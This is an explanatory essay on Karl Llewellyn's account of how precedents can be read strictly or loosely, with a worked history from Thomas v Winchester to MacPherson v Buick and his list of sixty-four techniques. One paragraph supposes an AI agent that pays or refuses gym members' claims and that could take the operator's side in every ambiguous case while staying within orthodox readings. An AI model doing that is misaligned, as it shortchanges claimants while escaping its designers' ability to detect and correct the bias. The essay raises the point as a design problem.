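# Llewellyn's leeways of precedent: how many ways a case can be read, and what constrains the reader

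## What does it mean to be bound by a past case?

In the United States, England and the other countries whose legal systems descend from England's, judges make part of the law by deciding disputes. Lawyers call this part the common law, to distinguish it from statutes, which legislatures enact. It consists largely of precedents, which are past decisions that later courts treat as a reason, sometimes a binding one, for deciding similar cases the same way. The American law professor Karl Llewellyn (1893–1962) spent some thirty years studying how much a precedent settles. He concluded that accepted legal method usually lets a court read the same past case in several ways, and that more than one of those readings is correct.

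### An invented dispute

A customer named Marsh hangs her coat on a hook by the door of a café. Staff at the counter can see the hooks, and the owner has put up no sign about lost property. While Marsh eats, someone takes the coat, and she sues the owner for its price. Her case begins in a trial court, where a judge or jury hears the witnesses and decides what happened. The trial judge rules for the owner because he knows of no rule that makes a café owner liable for customers' coats.

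Marsh appeals. The appellate court hears no witnesses. Its judges generally accept the facts as the trial court found them and ask whether the trial judge applied the right law. They decide that he did not and publish an opinion, a written statement of their reasons. They write that a business that invites customers to leave belongings on its premises must take reasonable care of those belongings. They add that a sign disclaiming responsibility would not have excused the owner.

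The holding (in older and English usage, the *ratio decidendi*) is the part of a decision that has authority for later cases. Here the sentence about reasonable care is the obvious candidate. The remark about signs is a dictum, a statement the judges did not need for their decision, because there was no sign. Later courts may find a dictum persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

Two years later, a thief forces open a locker at a gym in the same state and takes a member's phone. The member sues and relies on Marsh's case. The gym's lawyer can try to distinguish that case, which means arguing that the new dispute differs from it in a relevant way. She can argue that café staff could watch the hooks, but nobody can watch the inside of a locked locker. A trial judge has no power to overrule the earlier decision, which would mean declaring that it is no longer law, but the lawyer can ask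 the state's highest court to do so if the dispute gets that far.

*Thinking Like a Lawyer* (Schauer, 2009) distinguishes a court's duty to follow higher courts from its duty to follow its own earlier decisions. The first is close to a private's duty to obey a sergeant. The second, which lawyers call *stare decisis*, is more contested, and American courts did not settle into it until the nineteenth century. For Schauer, precedent constrains a judge only when she would follow the earlier decision even if she thought it wrong. A judge in another state who reads Marsh's case, finds it convincing and rules the same way has learned from the decision, but she has not obeyed a precedent.

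That still leaves open what exactly she must follow. Marsh's case might stand for a rule about coats on open hooks in cafés, or about belongings and businesses in general. No two disputes share all their facts, so a later court has to settle on some level of generality. Schauer thinks the earlier judges' own statement of their rule is the best guide, and that much of the mystery goes away once they have stated one. But he also points out that a reason is always broader than the result it supports, so judges who give reasons go further than the result strictly requires, which is the traditional mark of a dictum. On the strictest test, the sentence that makes Marsh's case useful to the gym member is therefore partly dictum. Llewellyn thought lawyers could respectably exploit this problem in either direction, by taking a strict view of precedent or a loose one.

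### Why courts follow past decisions at all

In *The Bramble Bush*, a book for first-year law students at Columbia, Llewellyn (1930) first defined precedent without relying on legal doctrine. In the broadest sense, he wrote, precedent is an official doing roughly what he or his predecessor did before in similar circumstances. It is to officials what habit is to a person and custom is to a society. Solving a problem takes time and effort, and people who have solved one are impatient with anybody who wants to reopen it. Llewellyn therefore expected precedent to influence every office, whether or not the officials wanted it or noticed it. Written records extend its reach, and so do lawyers. A court might prefer to ignore an inconvenient old decision, but a lawyer whose client would benefit from it will find it and press it on the judges.

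He then observed, without claiming to know why, that people come to see what they have long done as right and resent departures from it. He thought judges also had policy reasons to follow past practice. A new judge can learn from his predecessors' experience if he is ignorant and rely on their work if he is idle. The public can compare a biased or corrupt judge's rulings with past practice. And even if the earlier judges were foolish and biased, people who know that the court will follow them can predict its rulings and plan around them. Café owners who know about Marsh's case, for example, can hire an attendant or buy insurance, whether or not the rule is a good one.

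These reasons do not all meet Schauer's test equally well. Inherited experience gives a judge cause to read Marsh's case carefully, but much less cause to obey it once she has done so and concluded that it is wrong. Saved effort, the check on bias and predictability still give her cause to obey it, because all three suffer if judges reopen whatever they dislike. Schauer cites the American judges Louis Brandeis, who wrote that in most matters it is more important to settle a question than to settle it right, and Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote that judges' labour would reach breaking point if litigants could reopen every past decision in every case.

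Llewellyn also took the objections to precedent seriously. A weak judge's mistake can bind an abler successor. Conditions change, and the judges who first state a rule may phrase it badly or fail to foresee later disputes. Society needs both stability and change in its law, and he tentatively suggested that it needs stability most in large things and change most in details. He believed that courts in practice provided some of each, because a skilled judge could narrow a precedent she thought bad and build on one she thought good.

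The skill that lets an able judge escape a foolish precedent also lets a biased judge escape a sound one, and each use of it makes decisions less predictable and weakens the check on bias. Llewellyn passes over this drawback quickly. The reasons for having precedent at all therefore depend on how much leeway judges have and what else constrains them.

### Llewellyn and the realists

Llewellyn taught at Yale from 1922, at Columbia from 1925 to 1951, and at Chicago until his death. He was also chief reporter of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on business dealings that American states later enacted. Legal theorists know him best as a leader of American legal realism, a movement that took shape around 1930 and opposed the formalism of Christopher Columbus Langdell, dean of Harvard Law School from 1870. According to *Karl N. Llewellyn, American Legal Realism, and the Steadying Factors*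 (Covell, 2000), Langdell regarded law as a logical science in which scholars could extract a connected system of principles from decided cases, and judges could use that system to derive the rule for each new dispute.

The realists doubted that the rules in lawbooks explained the results in court. Llewellyn called those rules "paper rules" and contrasted them with "real rules", the regularities in what courts do. Leiter (1997), in *Toward a Naturalized Jurisprudence*, finds that all the leading realists shared one descriptive claim, that judges deciding cases respond primarily to the facts. They disagreed about much else. Jerome Frank, a lawyer who later became a federal judge, emphasized the judge's personality and the peculiarities of each case. On Schauer's reading, Llewellyn expected judges to apply general rules, though seldom the ones in the lawbooks.

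Three of Llewellyn's works matter most here. *The Bramble Bush* introduced the strict and loose views of precedent. Twenty years later, *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision and the Rules or Canons* (Llewellyn, 1950), an article in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*, restated the point about cases and extended it to statutes. *The Common Law Tradition: Deciding Appeals* (1960), a book of more than 500 pages, lists sixty-four techniques for handling precedent. According to *Llewellyn* (Cooperrider, 1961), a review of that book, Llewellyn wrote it to answer a "crisis in confidence" among practising lawyers, who had come to feel that nobody could predict what appellate courts would do. He replied that lawyers could predict quite well if they studied their courts as closely as they studied their rules.

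Readers disagree about whether this was a change of mind. Covell calls the 1960 book a "substantial retreat" from the radicalism of the 1930s. According to the introduction to *The Common Law Tradition* (1962), a law-review symposium on the book, Llewellyn had not changed his position appreciably. Covell has some support in a 1960 foreword, where Llewellyn largely took back an early remark that legal rules were "pretty playthings". But a retreat is hard to find in his views on reading precedents. The 1950 article repeats the 1930 claim in stronger words, and Cooperrider finds it again in the 1960 book, where each side in any appeal worth bringing can make a flawless case on the law alone. Over the years, Llewellyn became more interested in why results are still fairly regular.

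### The claim itself

Llewellyn argued in 1950 that past cases, even when read by the correct rules for handling cases, leave more than one correct answer to a disputed issue of law: "In fact the available correct answers are ..." Many lawyers, he wrote, mistakenly believe there is only one. Since the court always has to select an answer, the useful questions are which one it will select and why.

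The claim concerns disputed issues. In Schauer's example, nobody goes to court over whether "April 15" in the American tax code means April 15. Most law works without litigation, as when people pay their bills and insurers pay accident victims. A dispute tends to reach an appellate court only when both sides have an argument good enough to justify the expense. Schauer says Llewellyn knew that this makes appeals unrepresentative, and reads him as making a claim about hard appeals, not a general claim that law is indeterminate.

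Llewellyn called a reading "correct" if it followed from methods the profession accepts, even if other readings were wiser. He counted 26 different ways of treating earlier cases in the opinions that one good state court issued on a single day, all applied to the court's own precedents, and he judged them all sound. He thought it silly to talk of "twisting" a precedent, because that assumes the precedent had a single meaning to begin with. Both the count and the judgment that all 26 were sound are his own, and a lawyer with a narrower idea of proper method would presumably count fewer.

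Selecting, in his sense, need not involve agonising. Llewellyn thought that in about six appeals out of ten the judges see the sense of the situation so clearly that fitting the authorities to it takes almost no effort. *Legal Realism and ‘Working’ Rules* (2022) notes that by 1960 he accepted that a considerable share of appeals are "foredoomed", their outcome practically certain in advance. This is compatible with the thesis, because a question can have several correct answers even when only one is likely to be given. A lawyer may confidently and correctly predict that the court will apply Marsh's case to gym lockers, although the opposite ruling would have passed as equally orthodox.

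Llewellyn denied in the same article that judges may do whatever they like, though people often mistake his thesis for that claim. He wrote that courts work within limits "severely set" by the precedents and by the traditions of judicial office, and that reshaping authority in a way that is proper in an extreme case would be usurpation as a daily practice. In the gym dispute, the judges can extend Marsh's case to lockers or confine it to open hooks, but no accepted technique lets them conclude from a case about Marsh's coat that the member owes the gym a phone.

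Llewellyn also thought that rules make a difference. Some fellow realists came close to saying that orthodox rules hardly influence judges, and he remarked that he could not understand their position. *Legal Realism and ‘Working’ Rules* points to passages where he credits rules with narrowing the range of possible decisions. It is less clear how much they narrow it. The 1950 article supports the existence of limits but does not measure them, and Schauer attributes to Llewellyn the view that, in hard appeals, formal rules do little to constrain a judge who prefers a result on other grounds.

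The thesis also differs from a claim about judges' motives. Schauer divides realism into two hypotheses: that judges usually prefer an outcome before they consult the law, and that they rarely fail to find a legal justification for it afterwards. Llewellyn's point about several correct answers bears on the availability of justifications, and it could hold even if judges had no preferences. An indifferent judge would still face two sound readings of Marsh's case and need some ground for choosing between them.

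A designer who tells an AI agent (a system that takes actions for someone as well as answering questions) to obey the law faces the same difficulty. Suppose the gym lets such an agent pay or refuse members' claims. The instruction often works, because the law plainly forbids acts such as forging a receipt or ignoring a court order. But for the stolen phone claim, Marsh's case is the only authority. The agent can apply the rule as the judges stated it, in which case the gym owes reasonable care and may have to pay, or it can confine the case to its facts and refuse the claim. Competent lawyers would accept either reading, so the instruction to obey the law does not determine which one the agent uses. Something else will, perhaps its training or the wording of the gym's other instructions. The gym would rather not pay, and an agent that took its side in every such dispute might never depart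 from an orthodox reading, so the designer could not fault it for disobeying the instruction. Proposals to make AI systems safe by having them follow the law therefore need to explain how an agent should choose between acceptable readings.

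## How can one case be read both strictly and loosely?

### A knife and a springboard

In *The Bramble Bush*, Llewellyn started from the doctrine of precedent that lawyers regard as orthodox. Under this doctrine, the ground on which a court chose to rest its decision is, at first sight, the rule of the case. But judges have power to decide only the dispute before them, so a later court can re-examine the facts and procedure of the old case, work out what the earlier judges had to decide, and deny authority to anything they said beyond that. Llewellyn called this the strict view. A judge who wants to avoid following Marsh's case can point out that the café staff could see the hooks. The appellate judges never had to consider belongings that nobody could watch, so on the strict view they decided nothing about them.

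In the most extreme use of the strict view, a court announces that it is "confining the case to its particular facts". Llewellyn parodied the result: "This rule holds only of redheaded Walpoles in pale magenta Buick cars." He told his students that a court that says this has in effect overruled the earlier case. He thought judges avoid the word "overrule" because they feel it is improper to call an earlier court wrong, especially their own.

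On the loose view, a court has decided with authority every point on which it chose to rest the case or to rule after hearing argument, however broadly the judges phrased their rule and whether or not the facts called for it. Lawyers often treat dicta the same way, and some argue from sentences in old opinions without regard to the disputes that prompted them. The gym member's lawyer needs only the mild form of this view, because the judges in Marsh's case stated their rule for businesses in general, and a gym is a business.

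Llewellyn compared the strict view, which courts apply to unwelcome precedents, to a surgeon's knife, and the loose view, which they apply to welcome ones, to a springboard. Lawyers had written far more about the strict view. He thought this was because the people who write about precedent are good at the difficult work of narrowing a case, and they value a skill that only they have. He argued that the most respected courts also used the loose view, and that it was just as legitimate.

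He also called the two views contradictory. If a judge applies both to Marsh's case, the sentence about businesses both has and lacks authority in cases about lockers. Judges avoid the contradiction by applying the views to different cases. In a single opinion, a judge may read half of the older decisions strictly to limit them and the other half loosely to build on them. Llewellyn thought people had to see this to understand how law changes while still resting on the past.

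### Maximum and minimum value

He turned the point into an exercise, telling students to read each case for both its maximum and its minimum value as a precedent. To find the maximum, a student asks how much a later court that welcomes the case could fairly make it stand for. She writes down the court's stated ground in roughly its own words and may add dicta that look well considered, though these are slightly flawed authority. To find the minimum, she asks how much of the case even a hostile court would have to follow. At its maximum, Marsh's case imposes a duty of care on every business that invites customers to leave things on its premises, and it includes the remark about signs. At its minimum, it requires a café to take care of a coat on an open hook that the staff can see.

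A student who knows both the strict and loose readings of a precedent can argue either side of a new dispute, but she cannot yet predict who will win. To make that prediction, Llewellyn told her to use what she knew of the judges, the court's recent direction and the line of business concerned. He wrote that in most doubtful cases the precedents stay ambiguous until the court has decided whether each of them is welcome. An advocate therefore has to show the judges a technically sound way to reach the result she wants and persuade them, on the facts, that the result is good.

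Llewellyn used the two views to answer, in part, the complaint that precedent ties able judges to the mistakes of weak ones. The strict view takes skill to use, so past decisions bind an unskilled judge, which is just as well if his predecessors were abler than he is. A skilled judge can use the strict view to free himself from them. But this answer overlooks how easy the loose view is to use. By Llewellyn's own account, finding a sentence in an old opinion and applying it takes no great skill. A weak judge who does that may extend a careless phrase to disputes its author never imagined, and precedent then does little to restrain him.

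### The 1950 restatement

Llewellyn stated both views more aggressively in the 1950 article. On the strict view, a case holds only what was absolutely necessary to sustain the judgment. If the judges gave more than one ground, a later court may set aside any of them as unnecessary. Taken literally, this would let a later court set aside each ground in turn, because the others would have been enough. A decision with several good reasons would then, oddly, have less authority than a decision with one.

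Llewellyn also broadened the loose reading. Under it, the rule on which the earlier court rested its judgment also governs cases with plainly different facts, wherever the reason for the rule extends to them. A later court may even find a controlling rule that the earlier judges never stated, by saying that their case "necessarily decided" the point.

Lawyers often argue from a series of decisions, which Llewellyn said a court could correctly treat in three ways. The court can call the rule "too well settled in this jurisdiction to be disturbed" and apply it to a wholly new situation. It can observe that the rule "has never been extended to a case like the present" and refuse to apply it. Or it can rework the earlier decisions into a new statement of the "true rule", discarding some as misapplications and building up the rest. The first two descriptions can both be true of the same series,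 since a rule may be settled for familiar situations and untried in new ones.

### From a mislabelled jar to a broken wheel

A real line of cases on what manufacturers owe to people who did not buy from them shows how much this matters. Nineteenth-century courts generally held that a maker's duty of care came from his contract of sale, so only the buyer could sue him. The leading authority was the English case *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842). A supplier had contracted with the postmaster general to provide a mail coach and keep it in repair. The coach broke down and lamed its driver, who sued and lost because he had no contract with the supplier.

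New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, faced the question ten years later. Winchester dealt in medicinal extracts in New York City. His business sold a jar of belladonna, a deadly poison, under a label that read "dandelion". A druggist in the city bought the jar and sold it to another druggist upstate, who sold some of the contents to a Mr Thomas for his sick wife. She suffered spasms and derangement, and for a short time people feared she would die. Winchester argued that he had never dealt with the Thomases.

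In *Thomas v Winchester*, Chief Judge Ruggles accepted the general rule and gave two examples. A man who builds a wagon badly is liable to its buyer but not to someone who later hires it, and a blacksmith who shoes a horse badly is not liable to a rider who hires the horse. But Ruggles held Winchester liable because his negligence had "put human life in imminent danger" and, since he had sold the jar to a dealer, the injury was likely to fall on some later purchaser.

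Judge Gardiner took the narrowest ground in the same case, voting for the Thomases only because a statute made it a crime to sell belladonna without marking it as poison. A strict reader could limit Ruggles's opinion almost as narrowly, to criminal carelessness with poisons, because Ruggles stressed that the agent who prepared the jar would have been guilty of manslaughter if Mrs Thomas had died. Read as broadly as possible, the case makes anyone who carelessly puts life in imminent danger liable to whoever is hurt, regardless of what he sold or who bought it. A manufacturer's lawyer can also take a loose view of dicta and rely on the opinion's wagon example, so the loose view does not always help the injured person.

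Four later New York decisions developed the issue. Their facts and results below come from Cardozo (1916), in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, and from the dissent. The narrowest and broadest holdings come from applying Llewellyn's exercise to these decisions.

| Case | Facts | Narrowest holding | Broadest holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Loop v Litchfield* (1870): maker not liable | A maker sold a flawed balance wheel for a circular saw and pointed out the flaw. The buyer wanted a cheap article and took the risk. The wheel broke five years later, after the buyer had leased out the machine. | A maker who discloses a flaw to a willing buyer owes nothing to later users. | Makers of ordinary machinery answer only to their buyers. |
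| *Losee v Clute* (1873): maker not liable | A steam boiler exploded. The buyer had tested and accepted it, and the maker knew that his own test was not the final one. | A maker owes nothing to outsiders if he knows that the buyer will do the final test. | The risk to outsiders is too remote to make a manufacturer liable, even for a boiler. |
| *Devlin v Smith* (1882): builder liable | A contractor built a ninety-foot scaffold for a man whose workers were to paint from it. One of them fell and died. | Someone who builds a high scaffold, a dangerous structure in itself, owes care to the workers who will stand on it. | Anyone who makes a thing for other people to use owes them care if bad workmanship would make it dangerous. |
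| *Statler v Ray* (1909): maker liable | A large steam-heated coffee urn exploded in a restaurant and injured someone. | The maker of an inherently dangerous appliance owes care to the people near it. | The same duty covers any product that is likely to become very dangerous if badly made. |

The judges in *Loop* and *Losee* read *Thomas* almost as narrowly as possible. The court in *Losee* followed *Loop*, apparently taking more from it than its narrowest holding, since Cardozo mentions no disclosed flaw in the boiler. In *Devlin* the court instead read *Thomas* broadly. Judge Rapallo wrote that the circumstances seemed to bring the scaffold fairly within the principle of *Thomas*, a case about poison. The court applied that principle to exploding bottles of aerated water in *Torgeson v Schultz* (1908) and to the urn in *Statler* a year later.

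Then Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer. A wheel made of defective wood crumbled while he was in the car, throwing him out. Buick had bought the wheel from a reputable company whose eighty thousand earlier wheels had shown no such defect. It had not inspected this one, although a reasonable inspection could have revealed the problem. Buick argued that *Thomas* covered only poisons, explosives, weapons and other things whose normal function is to injure or destroy, but it lost by five votes to one.

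Writing for the court, Cardozo kept the principle of *Thomas* but dropped its illustrations, some of which, he said, "might be rejected to-day". *Losee* helped Buick, so he wrote that "it must be confined to its special facts", and pointed out that the buyer had tested the boiler himself. *Devlin* and *Statler* helped MacPherson, so he read them almost as broadly as possible. *Devlin* concerned a scaffold and *Statler* a coffee urn, neither of which is normally considered an instrument of destruction, so the rule could no longer be limited to such instruments. He even used a very broad statement of the duty by an English judge, Lord Esher, while admitting that Esher's colleagues had not fully agreed with it and that it might not be the law of England.

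He drew a new rule from these materials. A manufacturer must make a thing carefully if it is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb when negligently made, and if the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without new tests. The opinion is a good example of what Llewellyn described fourteen years later, because it reads one case narrowly and related cases broadly.

Chief Judge Willard Bartlett, who dissented, considered the same New York cases. He read *Devlin* and *Statler* narrowly, saying that the court had let outsiders sue only over things that were dangerous in ordinary use and had regarded the scaffold as one of them. But he read Ruggles's wagon example broadly, as evidence that the law on carriages was too plain to need argument. MacPherson's car had been moving at eight miles an hour, and at that speed, he argued, a bad wheel was no more dangerous on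 a car than on a carriage. Bartlett therefore relied on the half of Ruggles's opinion that Cardozo played down, and played down the half that Cardozo relied on.

Cardozo and Bartlett quoted different sentences from *Statler*. Cardozo quoted one saying that the urn could become "a source of great danger to many people" if its maker built it carelessly. Bartlett quoted one about "an article of an inherently dangerous nature". Judge Hiscock, who had written the *Statler* opinion, voted with Cardozo.

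*MacPherson* contains all three of Llewellyn's moves for a line of cases. Bartlett objected that a ruling against Buick would go further than any decision the court had yet approved. Cardozo called the doctrine of *Devlin* the settled law of the state and applied it to cars. He also reworked the whole line of cases around a principle that, he said, nobody in New York had ever disavowed, though courts may sometimes have misapplied it.

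It is debatable whether Cardozo was still applying that principle. He said that the danger still had to be imminent and that only the things meeting this requirement had changed. Feldman, in *The Distinctiveness of Appellate Adjudication*, argues that he abandoned the ideas of imminent and inherent danger and built a richer concept of negligence. Her reading has some support, since Cardozo dismissed the difference between "inherent" and "imminent" as a verbal nicety. Llewellyn's third move fits either description, which makes it the hardest of the three to distinguish from plain lawmaking.

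One might also doubt that Bartlett's reading was as orthodox as Cardozo's. A federal appeals court had indeed ruled the same way a year earlier, when the buyer of a Cadillac with a bad wheel sued the manufacturer. But Bartlett relied heavily on a 1903 survey of the authorities by a federal judge named Sanborn, who had conceded that his own view could not be reconciled with *Devlin*. Bartlett's position in a New York court therefore depended on his narrow reading of *Devlin*, which was perhaps strained, though he could cite Rapallo's own words in support of it.

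*MacPherson* also left later courts much room for interpretation. At its narrowest, it holds that the maker of a finished car, sold to a dealer for resale, must inspect the wheels it buys from others. At its broadest, it holds that any manufacturer who can foresee danger to users owes them care, because the duty comes from the law rather than from a contract. Cardozo said that the court was going only as far as the case required, and he left open whether makers of component parts were liable too. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 British decision about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, Lord Macmillan treated *MacPherson* as a considerable advance in developing the principle of *Thomas*. American courts were not unanimous. *Two Steps Forward One Step Back* (Van Detta, 2026) follows the decision through its first forty years and covers both its influence and the resistance to it in the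 appellate courts of Massachusetts and Mississippi.

Edward Levi, a law professor at Chicago, had used the same line of cases in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949). He began with *Dixon v Bell*, an English case about a loaded gun that Ruggles had also cited. Levi described law as a "moving classification system" in which legal concepts go through three stages. Courts first build a concept by comparing cases. They then treat it as settled and decide whether new cases fall under it. Eventually this sorting stops making sense and the concept breaks down. *Describing the Development of Case Law* (Henderson and Bench-Capon, 2019) uses his account as a basis for computer models of how case law develops.

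Levi's account covers change over time, which Llewellyn's classroom exercise leaves out. In 1852 a lawyer could have said that *Thomas* was only about mislabelled poison. By 1916 even Bartlett accepted that it also covered the scaffold, the urn and the bottles. Later courts had raised the minimum value of *Thomas* by building on it, so a student who worked out that value from Ruggles's opinion alone would have put it too low.

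### Two doctrines or one method?

A critic could accept this whole history and still deny that it contains two doctrines. On her account, a court always starts with the rule as the earlier judges stated it, which is the loose view. It follows that rule unless someone gives it a good reason to distinguish the case, and it takes the strict view only when it has such a reason.

The critic can draw on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, which describes a single duty to follow a binding precedent or distinguish it. A court that distinguishes a precedent must frame a narrower rule that keeps all the factors in the earlier ruling and still supports the earlier result. In the gym dispute, the judge could say that a business must take reasonable care of customers' belongings if its staff can watch them. Marsh would still win under that rule, though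 the gym member might lose. The judge would be adding a condition to the earlier ruling without saying that the café court was wrong.

This is a fair correction to part of what Llewellyn wrote, since "contradictory" is too strong a word for ordinary distinguishing. The same encyclopedia entry also casts doubt on the strict view as a theory of what a case holds, because courts usually treat the ruling the earlier judges announced as the holding, rather than narrowing it to the facts necessary for the result.

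The critic's method still leaves the judge a choice because it does not settle which reasons are good enough. Two philosophers of law have proposed limits on that choice. Joseph Raz suggested that a court may make only the changes that the earlier court would have made if it had faced the new facts, and Schauer suggested a presumption against distinguishing. Either rule would make the broad reading a real default. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts distinguish cases without consulting the earlier judges' views, and they do not typically act as if there were a presumption against doing so. Lower courts have the same freedom, so a trial judge who cannot overrule the state's highest court can still narrow its rule.

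A more demanding version of the method requires a court to treat the earlier decision as correct, and to distinguish it only if the new facts make a stronger case against that result than the old facts did. This rules out frivolous distinctions, such as one based on the colour of Marsh's coat. Cardozo's treatment of *Losee* would probably pass, because a maker has some reason to take less care when he knows that the buyer will run the final test. But Bartlett's argument could also pass, because if a slow car is no more dangerous than a carriage, a court has a serious reason to treat it differently from a ninety-foot scaffold. The method cannot resolve the two judges' disagreement about how dangerous cars were, or about whether any change should come from the legislature, as Bartlett thought.

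The critic's description also needs an agreed rule to start from, and the judges in *MacPherson* had none. They disagreed about whether the rule in *Thomas* covered things that are dangerous when badly made or only things that are dangerous in ordinary use, and neither proposed an exception to it. The description fits well in the many disputes where nobody doubts what the earlier case decided. Where lawyers do doubt it, a judge has to choose between a broad and a narrow statement of the rule before she can ask whether to distinguish the case.

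## What are Llewellyn's sixty-four ways of treating precedent?

Accepted method lets a court treat a precedent in many more ways than narrowing it to its facts or building on its broadest sentence. By 1950 Llewellyn knew of about a dozen techniques besides the 26 he had counted in one day's opinions, and in 1960 he listed sixty-four in *The Common Law Tradition*. The list takes up fifteen pages, with footnotes citing an example of each, and he warned that it was "above all incomplete".

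The law professor Arno Becht (1962), in *A Study of “The Common Law Tradition”*, explained how Llewellyn arranged the list.

| What the court does | Group | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the precedent | The precedent controls the court | 8 |
| | The court keeps some choice while following | 8 |
| | The "simpler types of creation" | 8 |
| | The court expands the law or turns it in a new direction without openly altering doctrine | 8 |
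| Avoids the precedent | Legitimate avoidance, without responsibility to the future | 4 |
| | Illegitimate avoidance, without responsibility to the future | 4 |
| | Narrowing | 4 |
| | "Killing" | 4 |
| Goes further afield | Fresh starts from old materials | 8 |
| | Enlarging the standard set of sources or techniques | 8 |

Forty years later, Mary Massaron Ross, an appellate lawyer in Michigan, described about two dozen of the techniques for other advocates. Most of the examples below come from her article, *An Advocate's Toolbox* (Massaron Ross, 2002).

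### Following

Half the ways on the list are ways to follow a precedent. In the most obedient of these, a court says that a rule is too firmly established to disturb and applies it. A court can also apply a rule while voicing doubts about it or disapproving of the policy behind it. The litigants get the same result either way, but lawyers can tell from the court's reservations that the rule may not last.

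A court that follows a precedent may also have to decide what form to give it. It can turn a bare result into a rule, or adopt the earlier court's reason in place of its rule. For example, if a state's courts had for years awarded customers the price of lost coats without saying why, a later court could announce a rule based on that practice and then follow it. A precedent in one area can also override a broader principle that would otherwise apply. In New York, *Thomas v Winchester* let courts set aside the general rule that a maker is liable only to his buyer.

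Llewellyn's "simpler types of creation" include following an old case whose facts are plainly different because the reason for the decision still applies. Judge Rapallo did this when he applied a case about poison to a scaffold. A court may also decline to apply a rule because its reason does not fit, as the gym's lawyer wants the judges to do with the café rule. Even this presumably counts as following because the court still uses the old case's reason to decide how far the rule extends.

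Another technique in this group gives a rule what Llewellyn called a "negative twin". The judges in Marsh's case said that a business must take care of belongings if it invites customers to leave them. A later court might infer that a business owes no care if it gives no such invitation, and treat the earlier judges as having considered and decided that point, although they did neither. The inference is also logically invalid, because a business might owe care for some other reason. Llewellyn included the technique because courts use it and lawyers accept it.

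The boldest ways of following precedent extend or redirect the law. A court can take a ground that was broader than the earlier case needed and apply it as far as its wording allows, or use both its wording and its reason to extend it to a new field. The café rule might then cover photographs that a customer leaves on a print shop's computer. A court can also quote a pure dictum and apply it as an authoritative rule. If another café puts up a sign disclaiming responsibility, a court could use the remark about signs in Marsh's case to rule against the owner, although no court has decided the point.

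At least sixteen of the thirty-two ways of following precedent therefore involve making some new law, so a promise only to follow precedent limits a judge less than most people would think.

### Avoiding, and the four illegitimate techniques

Eight of the techniques let a court avoid a precedent without accepting what Llewellyn called "Responsibility to the Future". He thought a judge used her discretion properly when she was ready "to do the like again" in a similar case. A court that uses one of these eight techniques settles the dispute but gives later courts little guidance.

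Some of these moves are legitimate. A court may recognize a rule but find "difficulty" in applying it, or say that it must decide each case on its own facts. If the judges in the gym dispute wrote only that, the gym would win, but nobody would know how they would rule on a case about an unlocked cupboard.

Massaron Ross names three moves that Llewellyn considered illegitimate. The first is relying on a distinction without a difference, such as holding that the café rule protects clothing but not phones. The second is misinterpreting or misclassifying the facts in the record, such as treating lockers inside the gym as though they were outside it. The third is knowingly disregarding a precedent without mentioning it.

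Becht's summary is ambiguous about how many illegitimate techniques there are. He divides the sixteen ways of avoiding a precedent into four headings of four, but then writes that the first two headings "have each four legitimate and four illegitimate techniques". Read literally, this puts all sixteen techniques under those two headings and leaves none for the other two, narrowing and killing. His total works only if the first two headings together contain four legitimate techniques and four illegitimate ones. Llewellyn's list therefore most likely contains sixty permitted techniques and four forbidden ones.

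The amount of law a court changes does not explain where Llewellyn drew the line between legitimate and illegitimate techniques, because he permitted overruling, which destroys a precedent completely. Massaron Ross's explanation is that a court acts illegitimately when it avoids a precedent without addressing it or explaining why it should not apply. This covers silence, and it also covers false distinctions and misdescribed facts if a sham explanation counts as no explanation. Another possible test is whether the court could openly admit what it is doing. Judges often write that they are confining a case to its facts, but no judge writes that she is relying on a distinction that makes no difference.

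Later in the book, Llewellyn attacked judges who consciously ignore or misrepresent inconvenient authority. Becht reports the objections that this practice weakens lawyers' confidence in the courts and is unnecessary now that courts may openly rework or overrule old decisions. Becht adds that the practice is probably rare. Llewellyn also preferred an open change in the law to an unconvincing distinction.

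His ban on silence assumes that courts owe litigants a public explanation. In *Reflections On Stare Decisis*, Hardisty (1979) asked what an American court is "bound" to do with its own earlier decisions. He suggested that it might have imposed on itself a duty to follow them, subject to specific exceptions, a duty to count them as a factor in favour of deciding the same way, or a duty to justify not following any that a party cites. He thought the actual rule, if there was one, was "murky". If the gym member's lawyer cites Marsh's case and the judges neither follow nor mention it, they clearly breach a duty to justify, but they could still meet a duty to count it as a factor by weighing it in private.

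Schwarz argues in *Cases Time Forgot* that judges can sometimes ignore even a controlling precedent. In the pattern he describes, later courts stop seeing the value behind an old decision as relevant and ignore its rule. Nobody overrules the decision, because that value still matters on the decision's own facts, but it no longer influences the law more generally. This is a fairly narrow exception to any simple rule that silence is illegitimate. Lawyers can observe that courts have neglected a case for decades, but if a single judge says nothing about Marsh's case, the gym member cannot tell whether the judge rejected her argument or overlooked it.

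A court can misuse even the sixty permitted techniques. In 1950 Llewellyn wrote that a technique is correct only when a court uses it to further what the court sees as the sense of the situation, so that "motive becomes a factor". A judge may properly confine Marsh's case to open hooks because she thinks it unreasonable to make gyms guard closed lockers, but not because the gym's owner is her friend. Her opinion could be identical in either case, so nobody could detect the misuse by reading it.

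### Narrowing, killing and starting afresh

A court that wants to narrow a precedent can limit its rule, whittle it down while claiming to explain it, or confine it to its exact facts, as Cardozo did with *Losee v Clute*. It can also undercut the precedent by challenging the authorities behind it. For example, a later court could object that the judges in *Losee* relied on *Loop v Litchfield*, which concerned a flaw that the maker had disclosed.

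A court can "kill" a precedent by declaring that it is no longer authority in light of a more recent decision, calling it a misapplication of the true principle, or expressly overruling it.

Not every court can use every technique. Hardisty noted in 1979 that a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, could not overrule that court's precedents and had to refer the question to the full court. Panels were reluctant to do so, partly because the judges would have to travel. A trial judge who dislikes a ruling by the state's highest court has even fewer options. The sixty-four techniques therefore best describe the options of a state's highest court, the kind of court Llewellyn mostly studied.

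The list ends with eight ways of making a fresh start from old materials and eight ways of enlarging the standard set of sources or techniques. Cardozo's reworking of the New York cases in *MacPherson* is roughly a fresh start. Elsewhere in the book, Llewellyn recommended a related procedure, the "area clean-up", in which a court straightens out a series of apparently conflicting cases and, if necessary, codifies them.

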